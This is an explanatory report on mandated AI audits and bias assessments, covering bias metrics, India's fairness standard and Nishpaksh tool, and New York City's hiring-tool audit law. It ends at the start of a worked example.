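# What government-required safety audits and bias assessments of AI systems involve

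## What an AI audit is and how a law can require one

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against criteria stated in advance. The auditor bases the findings on evidence and signs a report. Governments want audits mostly to address bias and safety. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or affects groups of people, such as a hiring tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men. Safety risks range from a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a model that could help someone build a weapon. Most audits have been voluntary, but the law now requires some. New York City has required outside bias audits of hiring tools since 2023. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway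 and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden.

The idea of auditing an algorithm is older than modern AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 813* (2026) describes the case of American Airlines, which began booking flights with a simple computer program in the 1960s and extended it to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit found that American's own flights came up first in any search, even when they were longer or cost more. The airline's president did not deny this to Congress and said the airline had built the system to gain market share, and regulation followed.

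### The six parts of an audit

An audit has a subject, criteria, evidence, an auditor, a report and a consequence.

An AI audit can examine a piece of technology or an organisation's conduct, and researchers disagree about how much of this the word "audit" should cover. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for checks of the technology and uses "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind it, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company that built it before any customer uses it, and because a good test result for one component doesn't show how well the company guards or governs the rest. Laws also differ, with audits in New York City examining a tool and those in Illinois examining a company's compliance.

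ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the international standards bodies use for checks of every kind, defines an audit as gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. A note adds that someone must define those requirements before the audit so that the auditor knows what information to gather. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list laws and regulations, published standards and the organisation's own policies among the possible sources of requirements. The source matters for AI because companies are often audited against promises they wrote themselves, and a company can pass by meeting a weak promise.

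Audit evidence is records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and that the auditor can verify, according to the ISO definition reproduced in the European Union rail agency's glossary entry *Audit evidence*. An engineer's statement that a model is safe does not qualify until something supports it. Evidence does not have to amount to proof. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's audit of federal agencies' AI duties, describes its standard as enough suitable evidence to give "a reasonable basis" for its findings.

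The auditor must not be responsible for the thing being audited. The glossary in ERA's *Audit* treats this as fundamental even when the auditor works for the same organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the audit report state the scope, the conclusions and the reasoning, how much confidence a reader may place in the conclusions, and the conditions under which they hold. They include the conditions because a company may change its model or the surrounding software at any time, and a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

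Another part of an audit is its consequence, which can be publication, a duty to repair the system, a fine, a ban on sale, or nothing. The standards bodies' definitions stop at the auditor's finding, so a law that requires an audit has to specify the consequence itself. It also has to settle the other five parts or leave them to someone else's judgement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers most of those five in its text, including details such as the lead auditor's signature.

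Much of what is called an AI audit has fewer parts than this. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published work on audits of whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. In aviation, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in a named quality standard. The comparison is a little harsh, since more than two thirds of the audits in the review were concepts or proposals that nobody had yet carried out. Still, it suggests that lawmakers who require an "audit" cannot rely on existing practice to define the term.

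### Neighbouring kinds of check

"Assessment" is a broad term, and an audit is one kind of assessment. Brundage and colleagues use the word for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) to cover assessments, evaluations, audits and verification by outsiders.

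An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't need a pass mark. For example, a tester might find that a model answers 40% of a set of virology questions correctly. That result becomes evidence in an audit once someone has set a maximum acceptable score. Any flaw in the test then also affects the audit, and the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors intend.

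A risk assessment describes what harm an AI system could cause in future, how likely that harm is and what the organisation that builds or uses the system is doing about it. That organisation usually writes the assessment, and it doesn't have to conclude that any requirement is met. An auditor may later check whether the organisation did the assessment properly, in which case the risk assessment is part of what the auditor examines.

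ISO/IEC uses "conformity assessment" to mean any way of demonstrating that something meets specified requirements, including testing, inspection and certification. The European Union's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for the procedure a company must complete before it sells or uses a high-risk system, one that the act regulates more strictly because of what it is used for. An audit can be one step in that procedure, but in many cases the company may carry out the whole procedure itself.

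Certification is a third party's statement that the requirements are met. An auditor can complete an audit even if it finds that they are not met, but a certifier issues a certificate only if they are, and can later suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is an authorised body's formal recognition that a certifier or other assessor is competent and impartial.

A regulator's inspection may look like an audit to the auditee (the organisation under audit) and cover the same documents. But the auditee neither picks nor hires the officials, who have legal powers and whose findings can lead directly to a penalty. An auditor hired by the auditee can usually only write a report.

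### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify checks by the checker's relation to the thing checked. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself or its own product. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the product, as when a bank examines a credit-scoring tool before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user.

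ISO/IEC count a check as first-party, not third-party, if an outside consultant does it on the organisation's behalf and under its control. A law that requires only an "external" check would therefore not rule out checks that the organisation controls.

Regulators are hard to place in this scheme. ISO/IEC lists them among the bodies that represent users, which makes their checks second-party, but ISO lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. The label matters little for regulators because their authority comes from the law.

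### Two borderline cases

Some developers test their own models and publish the results, and Twitter did something close to this. In 2020 it introduced an AI tool that cropped photographs around faces and other points of interest. Users soon noticed that the tool favoured white faces over Black ones and women over men, and Twitter later confirmed the pattern, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Such a test has a subject, evidence and a published result, but whether it is an audit also depends on the criteria and the auditor. It is a first-party audit if the company decided in advance what gap between groups would count as a failure and gave the test to staff who had not built the tool. Otherwise it is an evaluation that the company chose to publish.

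Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on first-party audits, though such audits may be honest. First, developers do not fully understand the outside risks of what they build. Second, the company that must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release is also competing to release it quickly. This puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow the audit's scope or sign off early. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models for a living, so they have a stake in the conclusion. But they can point to testers at the British and American government AI institutes, who found safety problems before release that developers then fixed.

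Journalists sometimes test a system without its owner's consent, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls one such test, ProPublica's 2016 examination of COMPAS, an audit. COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to the California committee's summary, it put Black people's likelihood of reoffending 77% higher than white people's, even after ProPublica controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and actual reoffending.

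The definition does not require the owner's consent, so the lack of it does not disqualify ProPublica's work. ProPublica was also more independent than most hired auditors could expect to be. But journalists usually see only a system's outputs, because owners treat the design as a trade secret, and no law requires owners to respond to the findings. The criteria were also open to dispute. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair by a different measure. On balance, ProPublica's work counts as a third-party audit if one accepts the journalists' measure of fairness, and otherwise as a very good outside evaluation. A legislature can remove that doubt by choosing a measure and writing it into law.

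### Three ways to measure group bias

Picking one is harder than it sounds. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, a hiring tool selects some of them, and somebody knows which applicants were qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 50 | 30 |
| Qualified | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 20 |

The selection rate is the share of applicants the tool selects, here 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The **impact ratio** is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Group B's impact ratio is 30% ÷ 50% = 0.60. The **difference in selection rates** is 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points.

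The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool passed. That is 40 of 50 in group A and 20 of 25 in group B, or 80% in both. The **difference in true positive rates** is therefore zero, and by this measure the tool treats the groups alike.

A tool can also select both groups at the same rate but treat their qualified members differently. Suppose it selects 50 people from group B too, but only 10 of them come from the 25 who are qualified. The impact ratio is now 1.00 and the difference in selection rates is zero. But a qualified member of group B has a 40% chance of selection, compared with 80% for one in group A. Anyone who looked only at selection rates would miss this difference and pass the tool.

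Even the two measures based on selection rates can disagree about which tool is worse. For example, one tool might select 4% of group A and 2% of group B, while another selects 90% and 70%. The first tool is worse by the impact ratio (0.50 against 0.78), but the second is worse by the difference in rates (20 percentage points against 2).

With the applicants in the table, a tool could do well on all three, but the gap between the groups would shift to the unqualified applicants. The tool would have to select 50 people from each group, including 40 of the qualified applicants in A and 20 of those in B. The other places would go to 10 of A's 50 unqualified applicants (20%) and 30 of B's 75 (40%).

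The right measure depends largely on how far one trusts the line marked "Qualified". If the employer's definition of a qualified applicant is itself skewed, for example because it demands experience that one group had little chance to get, then equal true positive rates preserve that unfairness. If the definition is sound, a gap in selection rates may reflect a real difference between these particular applicants. True positive rates are also harder to measure, because an employer finds out how people perform only if it hires them. The impact ratio needs only each applicant's group and a record of who was selected or turned down, which employers already have, and New York City built its hiring audits around it.

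A law or a standard has to set a threshold for the three numbers before a result, such as an impact ratio of 0.60, counts as a pass or a fail.

### What a government can do

The mildest approach is for a government to fund tools without requiring anyone to use them. India does this through the Safe and Trusted AI pillar of its national AI programme, which funds research, including work on bias mitigation and audit software.

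A government can also set voluntary standards. California did this in September 2026, when the governor signed two bills, one on outside organisations that assess AI systems and one that creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the first a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Several earlier California bills would have required outside audits of AI systems, but none had become law with that requirement intact when a committee reviewed them in July 2026. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order promised a voluntary assessment scheme, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports criticism of the administration for keeping the details private.

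Required self-assessment is the next step up. The organisation must assess its own system and keep or publish the result. Canada requires this of federal departments that automate decisions about people, and the European Union requires it of most companies with high-risk systems. A required outside audit, as in New York City and Illinois, is a step above that. Finally, officials can examine the systems directly. China comes nearest to this, since providers of many public chatbots must file a security assessment with the authorities, who review it and may run their own tests. A government can combine these methods. For some products, the European Union also uses notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments, and it gives national authorities the power to investigate.

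The main dispute is whether the law should go beyond self-assessment and require outside audits. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, summarised the arguments after a public consultation. Supporters said that outside audits catch false claims and that the market will not produce good audits on its own. One commenter thought that market incentives, if they had any effect, would favour lax audits. Opponents pointed to a lack of mature standards and to the cost, which the US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put at hundreds of thousands of dollars per audit. Others thought the cost was small compared with that of developing the system. As a compromise, the software industry's association BSA proposed that the law require internal impact assessments without involving outsiders. NTIA supported requiring independent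 evaluation "where warranted" and thought the costs were manageable.

The objection about cost has become much weaker for the biggest developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, according to MLex. The objection about standards remains more convincing, because few of the audits in the 2026 review cited any standards.

The table shows who must act under each regime and who does the checking. "Frontier developers" are companies that train models above a computing threshold set in law. "IVOs" are independent verification organisations, the outside assessors that California's new framework provides for.

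| Regime | Who must act | What is checked | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: Safe and Trusted AI pillar | Nobody; the state funds research teams | Whatever users of the tools choose | Whoever adopts the tools | Funding programme; no duty to audit |
| New York City: Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated hiring or promotion tools | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Independent auditor | In force; city has enforced it since July 2023 |
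| European Union: AI Act | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Risk management, data, documentation, accuracy, human oversight | The provider in most cases, a notified body in some | In force since August 2024, with duties in stages; in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Likely impact of an automated decision system | The department, with peer review for higher-impact systems | In force since 2019 |
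| China: generative AI measures | Providers of public services that could sway opinion | Training data, model outputs, security measures | The provider or an assessor it hires; the authorities review the filing | In force since August 2023 |
| Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act, including the developer's own safety framework | Independent auditor, yearly | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
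| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer; auditors and IVOs that take part | AI systems and models, against state law or safety standards | Registered auditors and IVOs | Signed September 2026; SB 813 takes effect January 2027 |

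## India's Safe and Trusted AI pillar: audit tools without a duty to audit

Through its Safe and Trusted AI pillar, India funds audit tools but does not require anyone to use them. The pillar is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) oversees. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 to give the country more computing power, data, trained people and AI models of its own. Safe and Trusted AI has the smallest budget of the mission's seven pillars, at 20.46 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) out of 10,372 crore, or about 0.2%, according to MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament. The pillar for computing hardware receives more than 200 times as much.

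### How proposals become projects

IndiaAI, a division of the government's Digital India Corporation, runs the mission. It publishes a call listing themes, and universities, companies and civil society groups propose projects. MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024), another answer to parliament, describes the pillar's purpose as producing home-grown tools, self-assessment checklists for innovators and governance guidelines.

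The first call drew over 2,000 proposals, from which the ministry had chosen eight by October 2024, as CDO Magazine's *IndiaAI Mission Picks 8 Responsible AI Projects* (2024) reported. Five of the eight concern bias or auditing:

- Nishpaksh, which measures fairness
- ParakhAI, for audits in which the public takes part
- Track-LLM, for testing large language models
- a project on bias in health care
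- a project that generates synthetic data to make up for biased datasets

The other three deal with privacy, with explaining what models do in security work, and with making models forget things they have learned.

The second call opened in December 2024 and drew over 400 proposals. A committee that included technical experts chose five, which the ministry announced in October 2025, according to The Tribune's *IndiaAI scales up safe AI efforts with cutting-edge solutions for Deepfake Detection*. The emphasis had moved away from bias. Three of the five projects detect deepfakes, and a fourth tests language models for security weaknesses. Only the fifth, on gender bias in agricultural language models, continues the earlier work.

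The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the standards body of India's Department of Telecommunications, is a partner in three of the first eight projects, including Nishpaksh and Track-LLM. TEC published a fairness standard before the mission existed, and Nishpaksh is an attempt to turn that standard into software.

### The fairness standard, step by step

The standard began as a plan for a voluntary assessment. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records a public consultation that closed in March 2022, and OpenGov Asia reports that TEC introduced the finished standard in July 2023. The standard comes from telecoms engineers, but organisations in other sectors can use it. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), two of whom work at TEC, describe three steps in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*.

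1. **Bias risk assessment.** The organisation answers a detailed questionnaire about where bias could enter, for example through the training data, the design of the model or the setting in which people use it. The answers place the system at high, medium or low risk, which affects how much test data it needs and how much bias is acceptable.
2. **Metrics and thresholds.** The organisation picks measures that suit the system's purpose, such as the difference in selection rates or in true positive rates, and sets a limit for each.
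3. **Bias testing.** The organisation compares results between groups, including in scenarios that imitate real use. A template sets out how to report the outcome.

The standard then combines the measures into a rating. It takes the method from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*. Each protected trait, such as sex, gets a Bias Index, and the system as a whole gets a Fairness Score:

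Bias Index = √(sum of (measured value − ideal value)² ÷ number of measures)

Fairness Score = 1 − √(sum of (Bias Index)² ÷ number of traits)

The ideal value is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio, so a perfectly even system has a Bias Index of 0 and a Fairness Score of 1. As an example, take the hiring tool from the previous section, which selected 50% of group A and 30% of group B. Two of the five measures below use the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selected. It was 20% in group A and 13.3% in group B.

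| Measure | Value | Ideal | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Impact ratio | 0.60 | 1 | 0.160 |
| Difference in true positive rates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in false positive rates | 0.067 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Average of the last two differences | 0.033 | 0 | 0.001 |

The squared distances add up to about 0.206. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a Bias Index of 0.20, and since the example has only one trait, the Fairness Score is 0.80. The 2022 paper proposes a tolerance of 10%, which makes 0.9 the lowest fair score, so the hiring tool fails.

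Nearly four fifths of that total comes from the impact ratio, so the score here mostly reflects one measure rather than a balance of five. The same thing happens in the 2022 paper's test on health insurance data, where the impact ratio for women was 0.75 and every other measure was close to ideal. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the data show no significant gender bias, yet the Fairness Score was 0.888, just under their own pass mark.

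A test on German credit records shows a more serious problem, which is that balancing the training data can turn a fail into a pass even when the model's decisions score slightly worse on fairness. In the paper's procedure, two of the five measures describe the training data and three describe the model's decisions. The original data scored 0.896, a narrow fail. After the researchers balanced the training data between men and women, the score rose to 0.914, a pass. Balancing had made the two training-data measures perfect by construction, but the gap in false positive rates grew from 13 to 17 percentage points. On the three decision measures alone, the score would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.888.

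This matters because developers may refuse to share their training data. Under the proposed procedure, the certifier would then skip the first two measures and note this on the certificate. The balanced credit model would therefore pass if its developer shared the data and fail if it did not, even though its decisions would be the same. This rewards openness, but it is odd for a fairness rating to depend on data sharing.

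Averaging across traits can also hide a problem. A system with a perfect Bias Index on two traits and 0.17 on a third gets an overall score of 0.90 and passes, even though the third index exceeds the tolerance. Readers of the report therefore need the separate indices as well as the overall score.

The rating also depends on who chooses the traits and groups. The 2022 paper acknowledges that someone could manipulate this choice to get a favourable result and leaves the question to later research. The question is difficult in India because bias may follow caste, region, religion or language as well as sex. A developer with no record of its users' caste cannot calculate a Bias Index for caste, and its system may get a high score partly for that reason.

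### Nishpaksh

The Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi (IIIT Delhi) developed Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial") with TEC. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes a web dashboard that follows the standard's three steps. The user first answers a questionnaire on seven areas: the data, the model, the surrounding software, the interface, deployment, human oversight and the system as a whole. The user then specifies the type of model, its task, and the measures and thresholds for the sector. Finally, the user provides a dataset with the true outcomes and each person's group.

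From these it calculates the model's accuracy and several fairness measures. It estimates the uncertainty in the results by resampling the data many times. It also looks for proxies, which are harmless-looking variables that stand in for a protected trait, as a postcode might for caste. The report contains the risk category, the sub-scores, charts, the Bias Index and Fairness Score, and the full questionnaire answers. The developer supplies those answers, so an outside auditor would have to check them against records.

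The tool implements most of the standard. Both cover only tabular data (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet) and supervised models, which learn from examples with known outcomes, so they apply to a loan-approval model but not a chatbot. A minor difference is that the tool's risk scale has five levels and the standard's has three. A larger difference is how they calculate the Bias Index. According to Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, the standard compares each measure with its ideal value, but the formula in the Nishpaksh paper compares it with the same measure for a "fair" baseline model. Under that formula, the baseline's own index is always zero, however unequally it treats people.

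The paper's experiment shows why this matters. The researchers used the COMPAS records of American defendants to train three simple models. They trained the baseline under a constraint meant to equalise outcomes between groups, and gave the other two race-related or gender-related data with no constraint. The published figures do not support their conclusion that the baseline came closest to equal treatment. The gap in favourable outcomes was 18.7 percentage points for the baseline and 10.6 for the "racial bias" model, and the gap in true positive rates was 22.6 points for the baseline and 9.4 for the racial bias model. Calculated from all five published measures, the Bias Index is 0.20 for the racial bias model and zero for the baseline. Using ideal values instead, as the standard does, reverses the order, with 0.18 for the racial bias model and 0.38 for the baseline.

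The results also appear to contain an arithmetic error. One measure averages the gaps in true and false positive rates and another adds up their sizes, so the second should be at least twice the size of the first, but the paper lists them as equal in size for all three models. The released software may not share these faults, and anyone can check its public code, but the experiment is weak evidence that the tool produces sound ratings. The experiment also used only race and sex in American data, although Prakash and colleagues justify an Indian tool partly by the need to handle traits such as caste and region.

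IIIT Delhi offers Nishpaksh's code on GitHub and on AIKosh, the government's platform for AI datasets, models and tools. It plans to add guidance on bias mitigation and support for other kinds of data. In late 2026 AIKosh listed 1,100 views and 4 downloads for Nishpaksh. The download count understates use because it excludes GitHub, but it is little evidence of strong demand. A more general fairness module on the same list had 17 downloads.

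### The other audit and bias projects

ParakhAI deals with people's experience of a system, which a statistical test can miss. Its builder, CivicDataLab, says on its *ParakhAI* page that it wants a framework for auditing systems that affect people's benefits, punishments or opportunities. The framework collects reports of discrimination, exclusion or unfair treatment from the people affected, and organises the work as a repeating cycle of public consultation, development, deployment and assessment. The page doesn't specify a measure, pass mark or form of report, so ParakhAI is closer to a method for gathering evidence than to a complete audit.

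Such evidence could still be valuable. Suppose a welfare system rejects people whose names are spelled differently in two databases. Nishpaksh would miss this unless somebody had recorded the mismatch as a trait, but the people who lost their payments would notice at once. However, the people most exposed to a bad decision may be the least able to report it. CivicDataLab says public engagement has to allow for differences in language, digital literacy and access to smartphones, so an auditor shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a good sign.

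Track-LLM, which Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham is building with TEC, is meant to cover the language models that Nishpaksh cannot test. The university's *TRACK-LLM* page describes a framework for testing both the models and the applications built on them, with attention to whether people can trust a system in the context where they use it. The university lists the project as under development and does not specify what the tests will measure. Neither Track-LLM nor ParakhAI is among the dozen tools AIKosh lists alongside Nishpaksh.

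Less is public about the health-care project. The ministry told parliament that the project is based at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur and titled "Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Bias Mitigation in Health Care Systems", but did not say which medical systems or patient groups it covers.

In the farming project, Digital Futures Lab and Karya will evaluate gender bias in agricultural language models and publish benchmarks that others can reuse, The Tribune reports. Karya has some relevant experience, since several of its staff worked on *Akal Badi ya Bias* (Hada, Diddee and colleagues, 2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi language technology that included fieldwork with women from rural and low-income communities. The women's ideas of what counts as gender bias varied widely. A benchmark for farming advice will face the same difficulty, because someone has to decide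 which answers are biased before a computer can count them.

The TEC standard offers little help here because it does not yet cover text. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene propose extending it to images, text and language models. One of their suggested tests swaps gendered words, like "he" and "she", and checks whether the model performs equally well on both versions. For a farming chatbot, a tester could ask the same question about a loan or a crop disease once as a woman and once as a man. The test is inexpensive to run and needs no data on real users, but it wouldn't reveal whether a model knows less about the crops or tasks that women usually handle.

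### What Indian law makes binding

None of these tools is legally required. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) points out that India has no AI-specific law. TEC's standards are also voluntary, including one it proposed in 2024 on the robustness of AI in telecoms networks, according to *MeitY and DoT working on projects for fair AI development*.

The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025, drafted by a MeitY-appointed committee, did not create a duty to audit. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". According to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), they encourage voluntary frameworks for reducing risk, supported by standards, audits and incentives. They also call for compulsory human oversight in sensitive sectors and a compulsory way for people to complain, but these recommendations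 bind nobody until a legislature, ministry or regulator acts on them.

The binding rules that the summary lists come from other laws. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 governs how organisations handle personal data, including in AI systems. The Information Technology Act and its rules govern online platforms, and amendments in 2026 cover AI-generated content and shorten the deadlines for removing harmful material. Banking, securities and insurance regulators enforce their own rules on technology and risk. Authorities can use these laws against some of the harm that AI systems cause, but the summary lists no general duty to audit the systems for bias or safety.

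India's AI Safety Institute has an advisory role. Under the guidelines, it is meant to do research, draft standards and testing methods, and give technical guidance to regulators and industry. The summary mentions no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

A duty to audit could come later. The guidelines' action plan starts with voluntary frameworks and a review of gaps in the law, then moves to common standards (including one on fairness) and amendments where needed, and leaves new laws for the long term. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) predicted that fairness certification would soon be a legal requirement, but India does not require it as of 2026.

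### Tools first or a duty first

The case for building tools first is partly practical, because auditors need a method and few published AI audits follow an established one. If a law requires audits before a method exists, each auditor has to invent one and nobody can compare the results. Small developers also benefit from free software. According to Outlook Business' *Govt, academia developing AI tools for bias detection, privacy and auditing*, the head of the IndiaAI Mission said the tools would let anyone building an AI application check it against AI principles and guidelines.

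The case for public money is also economic. Agarwal and Nene note that a company might not recover the cost of building such a tool, because IBM, Microsoft and Google already give away general fairness software. That software doesn't follow the TEC standard or calculate its scores, and a tool that does might never be built without a subsidy.

The case against this approach is that tools give developers no reason to use them. A developer that finds bias in its own system has to pay for repairs, delay the launch or keep a damaging document on file. It can avoid all three by not running the test. Developers that test voluntarily are likely to be those that expect a good result. Agarwal and Nene, who are government employees, write that organisations generally don't certify themselves on the basis of internal fairness checks, and that self-certification without outside oversight would not ensure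 accountability. The Press Information Bureau also acknowledges that current voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable.

Under one proposal, universities would set up fairness laboratories and audit AI systems for developers who volunteer. This would create no duty to audit, so it would leave out every developer that did not volunteer. Agarwal and Nene think universities are less likely than commercial auditors to have conflicts of interest. That is plausible, but it depends on who pays the universities. An experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat has produced unusually good evidence on how payment affects auditors.

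Singapore took the tools-first approach earlier. Its government launched AI Verify, a voluntary testing toolkit, in 2022 and made the software open-source the following year. AI Verify combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about the company's processes, much as Nishpaksh combines measurements with a questionnaire. Singapore later added a separate toolkit for language models. AI Verify reports its test results without setting a pass mark, while the TEC standard produces a score. A score is easier to write into a contract or a law, though the German credit example shows how much it can hide. Singapore also set up a foundation with large technology companies among its members, which gave AI Verify likely users from the start, and Nishpaksh has no obvious equivalent.

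On balance, the case for building audit tools before requiring audits is convincing in the early years of a programme, but it weakens once a tool exists and few people use it. India has now reached that point with Nishpaksh. The government could go further without a general AI law by requiring a fairness assessment for systems it buys or funds. It has taken a small step in this direction with the Indian language models the mission supports. Officials told their developers to prioritise bias mitigation before deployment and to build in stress testing, with particular care over caste, gender, religion, region and food practices, according to TelecomLive's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models*. The report mentions no penalty for ignoring the instruction and no outside check. The developers also could not use Nishpaksh to comply, because it does not work on language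 models, and Track-LLM is not finished.

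## Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Unlike India, which built audit tools without requiring audits, New York City required audits before anyone had settled how to do them. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in November 2021, bars employers from screening people with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set the formulas for these audits in a rule it adopted in April 2023, after two rounds of public comment, and began enforcing the law that July.

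### Which tools and employers the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation. It applies when an employer uses such a tool "to substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. It exempts spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

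"Substantially assist" could mean almost anything, so the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows it to three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion it reached in another way, for example through a recruiter's judgement.

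A small change in weights can therefore exempt a tool from the law. If an employer bases 40% of each candidate's total on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a written test, the law covers the tool. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the tool, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, the law no longer covers it. For the law to apply, a computer must also have worked out at least some of the inputs and their importance, so a points formula that a manager wrote by hand isn't covered.

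The law covers early screening as well as the final hiring decision. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it applies if the job is based at least part of the time in a New York City office, the job is remote but attached to such an office, or the employment agency is in the city. It doesn't apply to software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people are not yet candidates, so a tool that never shows a vacancy to older women, for example, needs no audit.

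The duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not on the vendor that built the tool. The vendor may still hire an independent auditor and share the results with its customers, so that each customer doesn't have to commission its own audit.

### What employers must do

Before using a tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit, or a link to one, in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. The employer must add the date it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

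An employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. It must tell them that it will use such a tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the jobs page is enough. Candidates can also ask in writing what data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it. The employer normally has 30 days to answer.

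The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or an accommodation, such as extra time for a disabled applicant, but the city's rule does not require an employer to offer another process. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, overstates this provision by calling it a right to "opt out".

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could in theory owe up to $546,500, and missing notices would add to that. The department can impose penalties only for a missing audit, summary or notice. It passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights, and candidates keep their right to sue.

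### The formulas and the four-fifths rule

The auditor's calculation depends on what the tool does. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor uses each group's selection rate.

If the tool gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates the scoring rate:

Scoring rate = people in the group who scored above the median ÷ people in the group

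The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest one to get the impact ratios. The auditor does this for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two, such as Black women and Asian men, so a full audit of one tool has 23 impact ratios. The categories come from the form on which US employers report their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination.

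Comparing combinations of sex and race or ethnicity can show gaps that comparing each separately misses. In the department's example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio for women is 0.82, and the lowest ratio for any racial or ethnic category is 0.58. But only 25% of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, which gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33.

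The department does not say whether 0.33 is acceptable, because Local Law 144 has no pass mark. Most readers of these audits take one from the EEOC's **four-fifths rule**, under which federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate (an impact ratio below 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group. The rule does not define illegal discrimination, and the EEOC calls it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*, a study of the audits that employers published under the law.

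Local Law 144 does not stop an employer from using a tool that scores below 0.8, or even below 0.3. In its guidance, the department tells employers to consult anti-discrimination law about what to do next. Under that law, a low ratio can be the start of a case against the employer if someone brings one.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 applicants and no two scores are the same, so exactly 500 people score above the median. For brevity, the table shows only five of the seven racial and ethnic categories.

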